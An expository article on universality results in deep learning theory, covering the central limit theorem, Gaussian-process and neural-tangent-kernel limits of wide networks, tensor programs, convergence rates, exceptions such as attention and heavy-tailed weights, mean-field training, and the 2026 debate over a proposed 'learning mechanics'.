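# Universality Results in Deep Learning Theory

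## What universality means and what it is claimed for in neural networks

Universality means that a stated quantity does not depend on a stated class of details, usually in the limit of a very large system. Physicists gave the word its modern meaning in the 1960s while studying materials near phase transitions, and mathematicians have since applied it to many results in probability. Deep learning theorists now propose universality results for neural networks. Some concern extremely wide networks, others concern the statistics of trained weights or how error falls as models grow, and a few concern what different networks learn. These results differ widely in how much they hold constant and how well established they are.

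### The central limit theorem

The number of heads in 100 flips of a fair coin averages 50, with a standard deviation of 5 (the typical distance from that average). The sum of 100 die rolls averages 350, with a standard deviation of about 17. If we subtract each total's average and divide by its standard deviation, both rescaled totals approach the same bell-shaped curve, the normal distribution, as the number of flips or rolls grows. Each falls between −1 and 1 about 68 percent of the time, and above 2 about 2 percent of the time.

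The central limit theorem states this in general. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent draws from one distribution with mean μ and finite, nonzero variance σ². Then the rescaled sum

Zₙ = (X₁ + … + Xₙ − nμ) / (σ√n)

converges to the standard normal distribution as n grows, whatever distribution the draws came from.

A universality claim is of little use unless it specifies which details may vary, which quantity stays the same, and what kind of support the claim has. In the central limit theorem, the distribution of a single draw may vary as long as its variance is finite. The Cauchy distribution doesn't meet this condition, and the average of a million draws from it scatters as widely as a single draw. The shape of the rescaled sum stays the same across the allowed distributions. The mean and variance are not universal, since they differ between a coin flip and a die roll, but rescaling the sum removes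 these differences. The claim is supported by a mathematical proof.

The agreement also weakens far from the center, where the probabilities depend on whether one is flipping coins or throwing dice. One hundred heads in 100 flips lies ten standard deviations above the average. The normal curve puts the chance of a result at least that extreme at about 8 × 10⁻²⁴, while the true chance is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, which is roughly ten million times smaller.

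Many other cases of universality have not been proved. Tao (2012) notes in *E pluribus unum* that universality is widely observed but does not yet have a satisfactory rigorous foundation in all cases. One of Tao's examples, highlighted in the physics blog post *universality in mathematics* (2016), is Benford's law, which describes how often each leading digit appears in tables of figures. The law fits the accounts payable of a large software company. This fit is a *measured* result, meaning a regularity found in data or experiments. A *proved* result is a theorem under stated assumptions. A *derived* result falls between the two and is a physics-style calculation without a full proof.

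Physicists usually think of a different example, the behavior of substances near a critical temperature. When liquid carbon dioxide and its vapor are heated in a sealed vessel, the difference in their densities shrinks to zero at a critical temperature T꜀ of about 31 °C. For water, T꜀ is about 374 °C. Just below T꜀, the density difference in both substances is proportional to (T꜀ − T)^β, where the critical exponent β is about 0.33. Certain magnets lose their magnetization with the same exponent. Systems that share such exponents form a universality class. Unlike the critical temperature, the exponent does not depend on the molecules. Physicists have measured and derived such exponents, but they lack a general proof. In a more familiar example from the mathematics magazine Plus, fluids made of very different molecules flow according to the same equations, which contain only a few adjustable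 parameters.

### Neural networks in brief

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, passes through a series of layers, each made of units. A unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The width of a layer is its number of units, and the depth of a network is its number of layers. In *learning mechanics*, a 2026 interview from Imbue, the deep learning theorist Jamie Simon gives a width of 10,000 and a depth of 100 as typical of today's large language models. Imbue is an AI company that funds Simon's research.

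The weights of a layer form a matrix, a table of numbers with one row for each unit and one column for each input. A square matrix turns and stretches arrows. Some arrows keep their direction and only change in length, and the factor by which they stretch is an eigenvalue. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) stretches the arrow (1, 1) to (3, 3) and leaves the arrow (1, −1) unchanged, so its eigenvalues are 3 and 1. A large matrix has thousands of eigenvalues, and researchers often study their histogram, called the spectrum.

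Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on average over a set of examples. Engineers compute the loss on the training examples and, as a check, on fresh ones, where they call it the test loss. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a short way in the direction in which the loss falls most steeply. Each step replaces the weights θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L is the slope of the loss and η is the learning rate. For a single weight w with loss (w − 3)², the slope at w = 0 is −6, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight to 0.6. The next step moves it to 1.08, and later steps bring it closer to 3. A much larger learning rate would move the weight past 3.

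Training normally starts from random weights, so the central limit theorem applies directly. A unit in a wide network adds up thousands of random terms, and its total roughly follows a normal curve whatever distribution the engineer drew the weights from. The spread of that total grows with the square root of the width, so engineers usually compensate by making the initial weights proportional to 1/√width.

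Networks can also differ in their architecture (the arrangement of layers and units), data, loss, learning rule, width and depth, or just in the random numbers they start from.

### Aggregate statistics, features and behavior

Universality results about networks also differ in which property stays the same. Many concern an aggregate statistic, a number or curve that averages over many weights or examples, such as test loss or the spectrum of a weight matrix. Others concern features, the properties of the input that hidden units (those between input and output) come to represent, such as an edge at a certain angle in a photograph. A result may also concern the trained model's behavior, meaning its outputs on particular inputs, including rare ones and ones unlike anything in its training data.

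Two networks can match on an aggregate statistic and still differ on individual inputs. Suppose two image classifiers each label 95 percent of 10,000 test images correctly. They may get the same 500 images wrong, or their mistakes may not overlap at all, in which case they disagree on 1,000 images. A kind of input that appears once in a million examples barely affects the average, however badly a model handles it. Even networks that behave the same way on a test set may use different features to reach their answers.

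The kind of universality that holds determines what someone can conclude about one model by studying another. An engineer who tunes the learning rate on a small network and reuses it on a large one needs only a few training statistics to carry over. A researcher who finds the unit a small model uses to track a sentence's grammar, and expects to find its counterpart in a commercial system, relies on universality of features. A safety tester who examines one version of a model and vouches for the next relies on a stronger form of universality, which covers behavior on inputs nobody has tried. The theorist Daniel Kunin says in the Imbue interview that if large networks had nothing in common, "every different model would require its own theory."

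### The case for a learning mechanics

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026), Simon, Kunin and twelve co-authors set out the broadest recent argument that networks do have enough in common for a general theory. They predicted a theory of training, which they named learning mechanics, that would resemble the mechanics of physics. They point out that researchers know the architecture, data, objective and update rule, and can record every weight at every step. A theory is hard to develop because so many parts interact.

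Their argument rests on five bodies of work:

- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. If one removes the nonlinear rule from every unit, the network can only compute a linear function, yet its training still shows a habit of realistic networks: it picks up the strongest patterns in the data before the weaker ones.
- Networks become simpler to describe in certain limits, above all the limit of infinite width, much as a gas is easier to describe when it has countless molecules than when it has a hundred.
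- A few measured quantities follow simple laws. Test loss falls as a power of model size, data and computation, and the curvature of the loss settles near a value that the learning rate fixes.
- Theorists have begun to untangle the hyperparameters, the settings such as width and learning rate that engineers choose before training, so that changing one no longer means searching for all the others again.
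- Similar phenomena turn up across architectures, datasets and tasks.

Only the last item is called universality, but the work on limits and on empirical laws also looks for quantities that do not depend on details. Under universality, Simon and colleagues gather three sorts of evidence. Different architectures often perform about equally well once computation, data and training recipe match. Datasets as different as photographs and sound recordings share statistical patterns. Separately trained networks often come to represent their inputs in similar ways, though how similar depends on the measure. Most of this evidence is empirical, and "comparable" or "similar" is a looser standard than the common limiting curve of the coin and the die. Simon and colleagues acknowledge this, and they list as an open problem in what sense large models learn similar representations. They argue that a precise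 answer would give grounds for applying theory developed on one model to many others.

They expect learning mechanics to describe mainly coarse aggregate statistics, and they favor accurate predictions of the average case over guarantees about the worst case. They say that the most lawful quantities in deep learning tend to be averages over many weights and samples, though most such averages obey no known simple law. They also expect the theory to fail for many small, handcrafted or otherwise special systems. An average-case theory may be what an engineer planning a large training run needs, but it is much less useful to someone worried about a rare failure.

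The paper answers that worry by dividing the study of deep learning into a physics, a biology and a psychology. Learning mechanics is the physics. The biology is mechanistic interpretability, which takes trained networks apart to find the features and circuits inside them, and the psychology covers a model's capabilities, personality and goals. The paper places learning mechanics farthest from the psychology, with interpretability in between, and says that learning mechanics is too low-level to settle questions of meaning by itself. In the Imbue interview, Simon compares this to neuroscience: quantum physics alone could hardly explain thought, but nobody can explain why a neuron fires without atomic physics. The comparison makes a fair case for studying all three, but it doesn't show that learning mechanics will help much in understanding a model's goals. The links to interpretability that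 the paper describes are largely plans for joint work.

### Doubts about its reach

*Quick Paper Review*, an April 2026 post on an online forum with a strong interest in AI safety, contains some of the sharpest published criticism. It finds a better case that some theory exists than that it is useful or broad. According to the reviewer, most work in the field explains after the fact what experimenters already knew. The exception is the maximal update parameterization (muP), a rule for scaling initial weights and learning rates with width so that settings tuned on a small network still suit a large one. Even muP, the reviewer argues, can be found by trial and error or derived from a toy model. The reviewer also says learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding the algorithm inside any particular network, let alone auditing one.

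The two sides disagree about whether the theory has helped in practice. The reviewer reports, from conversations with engineers, that academic theory of this kind has not helped with large language models. Simon says in the Imbue interview that the method built on muP was heavily used around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5 and has since become part of how people think about scaling. Both are secondhand reports about companies that publish little about their training methods. Even by Simon's account, though, the success is in choosing hyperparameters such as the learning rate, which doesn't show which features a model has learned.

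Within days, the reviewer partly relented. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* credits the research behind muP with cumulative progress and predictions confirmed in practice. The reviewer still considers the strong version of the paper's claim far from established. That version refers to a theory that explains why large networks perform well on new data, why particular architectures work and which features they learn.

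A related dispute is about how much to expect of a young science. In the comments on another of the reviewer's posts, *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, one reader compares today's theory to early twentieth-century physics, when physicists could explain only fragments of what happens in the sun until enough of their separate tools fitted together. The reviewer replies that physicists before the Second World War already knew what the sun was made of and how it produced energy. Deep learning has regularities such as scaling laws, but only a rudimentary account of how training produces capable systems. Jeffares and Van Der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, had already urged researchers to judge explanations of deep learning phenomena by whether they help the wider field advance.

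A 2016 experiment limits what any universality result can establish. Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on pictures with randomly assigned labels, which left nothing to learn except the list of answers. The networks memorized the labels, and one reached 95.2 percent accuracy on randomly labeled training images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The same kinds of network, trained the same way on the true labels, do well on new pictures. Performance on new pictures therefore depends on the data, and a theory based only on architecture and learning rule cannot predict it.

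Theory has trouble with frontier models, and one commenter on *Quick Paper Review* concludes that the missing complexity lies in the data. The reviewer answers that the learner matters too, since a rock learns nothing from any dataset. Simon and colleagues want a theory of both the data and the learner. The commenter also compares networks to materials. Almost any substance behaves like a gas under the right conditions, whatever its molecules, but the load at which a metal part cracks can depend on tiny flaws in that part. The commenter expects the properties of neural networks to be spread out between these extremes, because many more things about a network can vary.

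## Very wide networks whose features stay fixed

The best-established universality results about neural networks concern the infinite-width limit, which a network approaches as the number of units in each layer grows without bound. Before training, the outputs of a very wide network are normally distributed for a broad range of weight distributions. During training, networks of nearly every architecture follow the same simple equation if their weights have a particular scale. Mathematicians have proved both results. The equation holds because the hidden units hardly change, so the trained network still uses the random features it started with.

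### A wide network before training

Consider a network with one hidden layer of n units and a single output:

f(x) = n^(−1/2) [v₁φ(w₁·x) + … + vₙφ(wₙ·x)]

The input x is a list of numbers, and wᵢ is the list of weights leading into unit i. The dot product wᵢ·x is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The activation function φ is the nonlinear rule each unit applies, and vᵢ is the weight from unit i to the output. All weights are independent random draws, and the vᵢ have mean 0 and variance 1.

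For a fixed input, the n terms in the brackets are independent draws from one distribution with mean 0. If their variance is finite, the central limit theorem makes f(x) approximately normal when n is large. The same argument works for several inputs at once, because a combination of outputs such as 3f(x) − 2f(x′) is also a sum of n independent terms, one for each unit, and so approaches a normal distribution. The limit is a Gaussian process, which is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal.

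A Gaussian process with mean zero is completely determined by its kernel, the covariance between its values at two inputs. For this network the kernel is

K(x, x′) = E[φ(w·x) φ(w·x′)],

where E denotes the average over the random weights. Terms that pair two different units average to zero because their output weights are independent. That leaves n equal terms, and the factor 1/n cancels their number.

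The most common activation function is ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero. If the entries of w are normal with variance 1 and the inputs have length 1, then w·x is a standard normal variable. When the two inputs are identical, K is the average squared ReLU output, which is 1/2. When the inputs are perpendicular, the two totals are independent, so K is the product of the two average ReLU outputs. Each average is 1/√(2π), about 0.40, so K is 1/(2π), about 0.16. Across many freshly initialized networks, the outputs at two perpendicular inputs therefore have a correlation of 0.16/0.5, about 0.32.

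### Which parts of the limit are universal

The kernel depends on the output weights only through their variance, so setting each vᵢ to +1 or −1 with equal probability gives the same limiting process as drawing it from a standard normal distribution.

The kernel is less universal, so these networks can approach different Gaussian processes. If each unit passes on its total unchanged, K becomes x·x′, which is 1 for identical inputs of length 1 and 0 for perpendicular ones. The distribution of the first-layer weights also matters when the input has a fixed number of entries. Suppose every entry of w is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A ReLU unit then outputs 1 half of the time on each input, independently, so K is 1/4. For the inputs (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, which are also perpendicular, one of the two totals is always zero, so K is 0. Normally distributed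 weights give 0.16 for both pairs.

The same division holds in deep networks. Hanin (2021), in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes*, proved that fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer below, converge to a Gaussian process for any weight distribution with mean 0, a fixed variance and finite higher moments. The kernel follows a recursion from one layer to the next:

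K_next(x, x′) = C_b + C_W E[φ(z) φ(z′)]

Here z and z′ are jointly normal, with covariance given by the previous layer's kernel. C_W sets the variance of the weights, and C_b sets the variance of the biases, the constants added to each unit's weighted sum. The recursion starts from the first layer, where the weight distribution still matters.

Depth also changes the kernel. In a ReLU network without biases and with normal first-layer weights, the outputs at two perpendicular inputs have a correlation of 0.32 with one hidden layer, 0.49 with two and 0.60 with three. Biases are another exception. They usually don't shrink as the width grows, so a single bias can still contribute noticeably to the final sum. Hanin assumes normal biases because the result is false for other fixed bias distributions.

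### Proofs for deep networks and many architectures

Radford Neal gave the argument for one hidden layer in the mid-1990s. Deeper layers complicate it because their units all receive the same random numbers from the layer below, which makes the units depend on one another at finite width.

In his proof, Hanin first holds the last hidden layer fixed. Each output is then a sum of many independent terms, so the central limit theorem applies. The sum's variance is still random, but it is an average of φ² over the layer's units, which depend on one another so weakly that the average converges to its expected value as the layer widens. Once the variance is constant, the outputs no longer share any randomness, so they are independent as well as normal. In his thesis, Neal had treated the outputs as independent at any width, an error Hanin corrects.

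Hanin's theorem varies the weights and keeps the architecture fixed. Greg Yang, then at Microsoft Research, varied the architecture instead. Yang's *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* (2019) introduced tensor programs, a small language for describing what a network computes. Its basic version has two instructions, one that multiplies a vector by a random matrix and one that applies a nonlinear function entry by entry to one or more vectors. A theorem that holds for every program in this language also holds for every network the language can express.

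The main difficulty is that many architectures use the same matrix repeatedly. A recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, multiplies by the same weights at each step. The result of the first multiplication carries information about the matrix, so the matrix can no longer be treated as newly drawn at random. Yang's proof keeps track of this information. A normally distributed matrix remains normally distributed in the directions that earlier multiplications did not involve, so each new product splits into a new random normal part and a part determined by the earlier results. The technique comes from the theory of spin glasses, which are disordered magnets.

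By the resulting master theorem, the entries of each vector in a program behave in the limit like independent draws from a single distribution, which can be computed from the program's instructions. In *Tensor Programs I* (2019), Yang used this to prove that the Gaussian-process limit holds for convolutional, recurrent and many other networks. *Tensor Programs II* (2020) proved a similar result for the kernel that governs training. These proofs assume normally distributed weights, although *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) also treats a setting with other distributions.

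### How quickly networks approach the limit

An infinite-width limit is of little use if real networks are far from it. In the past two years, mathematicians have bounded this distance for much broader classes of networks. They often use the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another.

Giovagnini, Kotitsas and Romito (2026), in *Universality in Deep Neural Networks*, obtained such bounds with the Lindeberg exchange, a method from the 1920s for proving the central limit theorem. It is easiest to follow for an ordinary sum S = (X₁ + … + Xₙ)/√n, where each X has mean 0 and variance 1. Replace the X's one at a time with standard normal variables Y, and measure the effect on the average of some smooth function F(S). Let H be the rest of the sum at the moment of one replacement. A Taylor expansion gives

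F(H + X/√n) = F(H) + F′(H)X/√n + F″(H)X²/(2n) + remainder.

The same expansion holds with Y in place of X. On average, the F′ terms vanish because X and Y both have mean 0, and the F″ terms agree because the variances match. Only the remainders differ. They are at most M|X|³/(6n^(3/2)) and M|Y|³/(6n^(3/2)), where M is the largest absolute value of the third derivative of F. After n replacements, the total error is at most a constant times M/√n. For coin flips of ±1, the constant is about 0.43, so at n = 10,000 the average of F shifts by at most 0.0043M. The limit is universal because it depends only on the mean and variance of the X's.

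In a deep network the exchange runs backward from the output:

1. Replace the last layer's weights with normal ones of the same mean and variance. The network has only a few outputs, so the ordinary argument applies and the error is of order 1/√n.
2. Move to the layer before it. These weights feed n units instead of a few, and the ordinary bound picks up a factor of n³, which makes it worthless.
3. Average over the last layer's weights, which are now normal. After this averaging, the result depends on the hidden units only through the mean of φ² across the layer. A single unit contributes about 1/n to that mean, and this small share cancels the factor of n³. The error is again of order 1/√n.
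4. Repeat for each earlier layer down to the second. The first layer's weights are normal by assumption.
5. Compare the network, whose weights are now all normal, with its infinite-width limit by means of earlier theorems.

With normally distributed biases, the total error in Wasserstein distance is of order 1/√n when all hidden layers have width n. For a stricter version of the distance, which weighs large discrepancies more heavily, the stated theorem gives only n^(−1/8). The proof also requires a bounded activation function with three bounded derivatives, which excludes ReLU. Without biases, the number of derivatives required grows with depth and reaches 12 at three hidden layers.

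*Wide neural networks with general weights* (Celli, 2026) proves the same 1/√n rate by a different method that does cover ReLU. This method requires a stronger condition on the weights. For three hidden layers and a single input, the average of the 80th power of a weight must be finite. Normal and bounded weights satisfy this, but many distributions with heavier tails do not. *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) had earlier proved a bound for general weights under milder conditions, but with a slower rate.

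The rate of convergence depends more on the distribution of the weights than the limit does. According to Celli's review of earlier work, networks with normal weights approach the limit at a rate of 1/n for a single input, where n is the width, which is faster than 1/√n. At a width of 10,000, 1/n is 0.0001 and 1/√n is 0.01, before any constants.

Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan (2026), in *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs*, proved the 1/√n rate for a large class of tensor programs, including recurrent networks. Yang's master theorem gives no rate, but it allows a wider range of activation functions. Agazzi and colleagues assume normal weights, whereas Celli's result allows many weight distributions but applies only to fully connected networks.

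### Where the Gaussian limit fails

The Gaussian limit fails for weights with infinite variance, for standard attention layers and for networks whose depth grows with their width. In each case the output behaves like a Gaussian variable whose variance remains random as the network widens.

The central limit theorem does not apply to weights with infinite variance. Their sums, rescaled differently, approach a stable distribution, one of a heavy-tailed family that includes the Cauchy distribution. This limit has its own universality, as *α-Stable convergence of heavy-tailed infinitely-wide neural networks* (2021) extends the result to a class of weight distributions with matching tails. *Deep Kernel Posterior Learning under Infinite Variance Prior Weights* (2024) shows that the limit becomes Gaussian again once one fixes a random scale for each layer.

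As a network with normal weights widens, each unit's share of the output vanishes, but with infinite-variance weights a few units keep a noticeable share. Neal observed this in the 1990s, and *Deep Stable neural networks* (2021) describes such weights as able to represent hidden features. Few engineers initialize networks this way, but training may itself produce heavy-tailed weights, and *Stable behaviour of infinitely wide deep neural networks* (2020) cites evidence of them in trained image networks.

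Attention is a more practical exception, because it is central to the transformer, the architecture behind large language models. For each token, or piece of text, an attention layer computes a weighted average of information from other tokens. The weights come from similarity scores, which the layer converts into positive numbers that add up to 1. Each score is the dot product of two vectors with n entries, divided by √n. Since the dot product is a sum of n random terms, the score stays random however large n becomes.

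Suppose a layer has one attention head (one set of scores) and two tokens whose contributions are independent with variance 1. If the head weights the tokens equally, the output has variance 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. If all the weight goes to one token, the variance is 1. Because the scores are random at initialization, the variance differs between networks. The output's distribution across networks is therefore a mixture of normal distributions with different variances, which is not normal.

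In *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer*, Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi (2025) proved that this mixture is the correct limit for a fixed number of heads. In simulations with two heads and four tokens, the output distribution approached the predicted curve as the width rose from 16 to 1,024. Earlier theorems established a Gaussian limit for modified versions of the layer. One version divides the scores by n instead of √n, which sends them all to zero, so the layer no longer compares tokens. Another takes the number of heads to infinity, but practical models typically have between 1 and 128. Theorists who say that the Gaussian limit holds for transformers generally mean one of these versions.

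Depth causes trouble because small random errors in the variance multiply from layer to layer. Celli reports a known formula for ReLU networks in which depth and width grow together at a fixed ratio a. Up to a constant that depends on the input, the output is distributed as

Z₁ exp(−μ + √μ Z₂), with μ = 5a/4,

where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard normal variables. With a width of 10,000 and a depth of 100, μ is 0.0125, and the random factor multiplying Z₁ varies by only about 11 percent from network to network. If depth equals width, μ is 1.25 and the median factor is about 0.29. A few networks with enormous outputs then account for much of the variance. Celli proved that a Gaussian limit survives for general weights if the depth grows no faster than the cube root of log₂ n, but this quantity is only about 2.4 at a width of 10,000.

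Many modern networks use residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. *The Future is Log-Gaussian* (Li, 2021) found that the Gaussian limit describes even basic properties of these networks poorly when depth is proportional to width. A limit involving a variable whose logarithm is normally distributed describes them much better.

### How training reduces to a fixed kernel

A similar averaging over many units simplifies training. Let ∇f(x) be the gradient of the output, the list of rates at which f(x) changes as each weight changes. A step of gradient descent on a training example x₁ changes the weights by −ηL′∇f(x₁), where η is the learning rate and L′ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output. For small changes in the weights, the output at any other input x then changes by about

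−ηL′ Θ(x, x₁), where Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′).

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced this Θ in *Neural Tangent Kernel* and named it the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output on another.

In the one-hidden-layer network, the slope of f with respect to vᵢ is φ(wᵢ·x)/√n, and the slope with respect to wᵢ is vᵢφ′(wᵢ·x)x/√n. Multiplying the slopes at two inputs and adding over all weights gives

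Θ(x, x′) = (1/n) Σᵢ [φ(wᵢ·x)φ(wᵢ·x′) + vᵢ²φ′(wᵢ·x)φ′(wᵢ·x′)(x·x′)].

This is an average over n units, so it approaches a constant as n grows. For ReLU with normal weights and unit inputs, the constant is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 when the inputs are identical and about 0.16 when they are perpendicular. Suppose f(x₁) is 0, the target is 1, the loss is half the squared error and the learning rate is 1. A single step raises f(x₁) to about 1 and increases the output at a perpendicular input by about 0.16.

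The hidden units barely change during that step. Each weight changes by about 1/√n, and so does the total wᵢ·x that a unit receives. At n = 10,000, that total changes by about 0.01, which is about 1 percent of its typical size of 1. Each unit's contribution to the output changes by about 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Gradient descent pushes all 10,000 contributions in the same direction, so together they move the output by about 1. If their signs were random, the output would move by only about 0.01.

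Since the units barely move, Θ keeps its initial value throughout training. Under a squared loss and very small steps, the vector of errors on the training set then shrinks as

f_t − y = exp(−ηΘt)(f₀ − y),

where y holds the targets, t counts the steps and Θ is the matrix of kernel values between training inputs. For two perpendicular training inputs, this matrix has rows (1, 0.16) and (0.16, 1). Its eigenvalues are 1.16 for the arrow (1, 1) and 0.84 for (1, −1). The part of the error that both examples share therefore disappears faster than the part in which they differ.

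Training ends at the solution of kernel regression, an older statistical method. If the network initially outputs zero, its final prediction at x is a sum of the similarities Θ(x, xᵢ) to the training examples, weighted to fit the targets. Theorists call this the kernel regime, or lazy training. Simon and colleagues count lazy training and its opposite, rich training, in which features change, among the limits most useful to a general theory.

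### Why the theorem for nearly every architecture rules out new features

Jacot and colleagues worked with fully connected networks. Yang and Littwin (2021), in *Tensor Programs IIb*, proved that the same description of training holds for any architecture that a tensor program can express. Their theorem has these conditions:

- The activation functions have derivatives that grow no faster than a polynomial.
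- Every weight matrix that connects two wide layers is a matrix of trainable numbers divided by √n, and the trainable numbers start as independent standard normal draws.
- Training uses stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a sample of the data, with a loss that satisfies a continuity condition.
- The architecture, the depth, the data and the number of training steps stay fixed while the width goes to infinity.

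Under these conditions, the output at every input and every step converges to the solution of

f_{t+1}(x) − f_t(x) = −Θ(x, x_t) L′(f_t(x_t)),

where x_t is the example used at step t and the learning rate is 1. Other learning rates and batch sizes need only minor changes. The form of the equation is universal. The kernel Θ differs between a convolutional network and a transformer, so the two still make different predictions. The earlier caveat about attention applies here too, since standard tensor programs handle it only with scores divided by n.

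In the proof, Yang and Littwin write the whole training run, including every weight update, as one tensor program. For each hidden vector x, they track the change per step multiplied by √n. The master theorem shows that the entries of this product are of order 1, so the actual change is of order 1/√n. They then break the change in the output into a sum over paths through the network. Pairs of paths that pass through different sequences of weight matrices cancel on average. The remaining terms depend on the hidden vectors and their gradients, which have hardly moved, so their initial values can replace the current ones. The sum of these terms is the NTK at initialization.

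The general framework is useful when a weight matrix and its transpose (the matrix with its rows and columns swapped) can't be treated as independent. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients, multiplies by the transpose of each weight matrix. At initialization, theorists can assume the two are independent and still get the right kernel. After one training step, this assumption fails badly. In a network with two hidden layers, it would imply that the output never changes.

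The kernel stays constant because the hidden vectors stay almost constant, which the proof establishes for every architecture it covers. The same estimate therefore implies both that the training equation is universal and that the network learns no features. If one removes the output layer after training and reuses the hidden layers for another task, they are no better in the limit than those of an untrained network. This conclusion depends on how the weights scale with width. Under mean-field scaling or muP, for example, hidden units can change by an amount that does not vanish as width grows.

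### What fixed features cost

A counting argument shows how much extra data a fixed kernel can need. Suppose each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1 at random, and the target is the product of two particular entries. The learner is not given the positions of these two entries. With d = 1,000, there are 499,500 possible pairs, and the products for different pairs are uncorrelated.

A kernel method trained on m examples predicts with a weighted sum of m functions, one for each training input. The labels affect only the weights. Because the 499,500 possible targets are uncorrelated, sums of the same m functions can capture at most a fraction m/499,500 of a target's variance, averaged over all the pairs. With 10,000 examples that is 2 percent, and capturing half the variance takes about 250,000 examples. The bound applies to any kernel chosen without knowledge of the pair, including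 the NTK of every architecture, so an architecture that exceeds this fraction on some pairs must fall below it on others.

The number of examples that a kernel needs therefore grows as d². Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that an ordinary ReLU network with one hidden layer can learn this kind of target from a number of examples that grows as d times a power of log d. The network does so by changing its hidden units until some of them respond to the relevant entries. The gap between the two methods is proved, although the task is artificial and was chosen to expose the weakness of kernels.

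The gap is smaller on photographs. In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, Arora, Du, Hu and colleagues (2019) computed the exact NTK of a convolutional network and tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. The kernel classified about 77 percent of the test pictures correctly, and the corresponding finite network, trained without some of the usual aids, did about 6 percentage points better. In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz, Pennington and colleagues (2020) found that kernels outperformed finite fully connected networks but fell behind finite convolutional ones. Fixed features are therefore not always a handicap, and comparing test accuracy alone is a poor way to judge whether a network has learned features.

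A good architecture can provide some of the structure that a network would otherwise have to find through feature learning. Convolutional networks, for example, apply the same small filter to every patch of an image. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, analyzed infinitely wide convolutional networks and found that when the target depends on small neighborhoods of the input, they can avoid the curse of dimensionality, the rapid growth in the data needed as inputs get larger. The architecture builds this locality into the kernel before training.

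### Fine-tuning as a possible case of the kernel regime

The kernel regime may describe fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a new task, even if it describes training from scratch poorly. A large language model already has useful features before fine-tuning, so small changes to its weights may be enough. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 14 language tasks. Fine-tuning often followed kernel dynamics when the task was phrased as filling in a missing word, which resembles the model's pretraining task.

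In this case the kernel comes from the gradients of the pretrained model instead of those of a randomly initialized network. It depends on what the model learned in pretraining, so the theorems about random initialization cannot predict it, and two models with different pretraining may have quite different kernels.

Evidence from task arithmetic also suggests that the kernel picture of fine-tuning, which treats the model as linear in its weights, is incomplete. In task arithmetic, engineers subtract a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights and add the difference back to the original model, often with differences from other tasks, to combine skills. Favero found that linear fine-tuning does not explain why this works, although forcing a model to behave linearly makes task arithmetic work better.

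## Very wide networks whose features change

A very wide network can learn features if its output is divided by its width n instead of √n and the learning rate is raised to match. Such networks also provably approach an infinite-width limit. This limit is less universal than the kernel regime, because the outcome depends on the data and on how the network is initialized. Work on this limit has still produced the field's best-known practical tool, the muP rules for reusing a small network's learning rate on a large one.

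### Dividing the output by n

Take the network with one hidden layer from the previous section and change only the factor in front:

f(x) = (1/n) [v₁φ(w₁·x) + … + vₙφ(wₙ·x)]

The derivative of f with respect to any weight is now of order 1/n. With a learning rate of order 1, each weight and the output would move by only about 1/n per step. Making the learning rate proportional to n lets the output and each hidden unit move by order 1.

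Suppose again that a ReLU network trains on one input x of length 1, with target 1, half the squared error as its loss, and a learning rate of n. The initial output is close to zero, of order 1/√n. One step adds φ(wᵢ·x) to each output weight vᵢ, and adds vᵢ to the total wᵢ·x of every unit whose total is positive. A unit that starts with a total of 0.5 and an output weight of 1 ends the step with both at 1.5. If its output weight is −1 instead, its total falls to −0.5, so it no longer responds to x. In the kernel regime with 10,000 units, the total would have changed by about 0.01 in either case.

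If the output weights start at +1 or −1 with equal probability, the output rises to about 0.94. The NTK, which treats the gradients as constant, predicts a rise to 1. The difference comes from the change in the hidden units.

### A moving distribution of neurons

The output is now a plain average over units, so it depends only on what fraction of the units have each combination of weights. Let ρ be the distribution of the pairs θ = (v, w). As n grows, the output becomes

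f(x) = ∫ vφ(w·x) dρ(v, w).

With small steps, each unit moves through the space of possible weights with velocity −∇Ψ(θ), where

Ψ(θ) = E[L′(f(x)) vφ(w·x)].

Here E is the average over the training data, and L′ is again the slope of the loss. Units move but never appear or vanish, so the distribution follows the same kind of equation as a flowing fluid:

∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ∇Ψ)

Units affect one another only through the shared output f. Physicists call this kind of description a mean-field limit. Three teams published versions of it for neural networks in 2018: Mei, Montanari and Nguyen; Chizat and Bach; and Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden.

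Mei, Montanari and Nguyen proved that a finite network stays close to this flow over any fixed training time T, under smoothness conditions. The initial error is about 1/√n, because the n units are a sample from ρ. An error in the output changes the velocity of every unit, which can increase the error further, so the error bound grows roughly as e^(CT)/√n for some constant C. If C is 1 and n is 10,000, this bound reaches 1 at T = 4.6. A million units extend that time only to 6.9. Real networks may stay close for much longer than the theorem guarantees.

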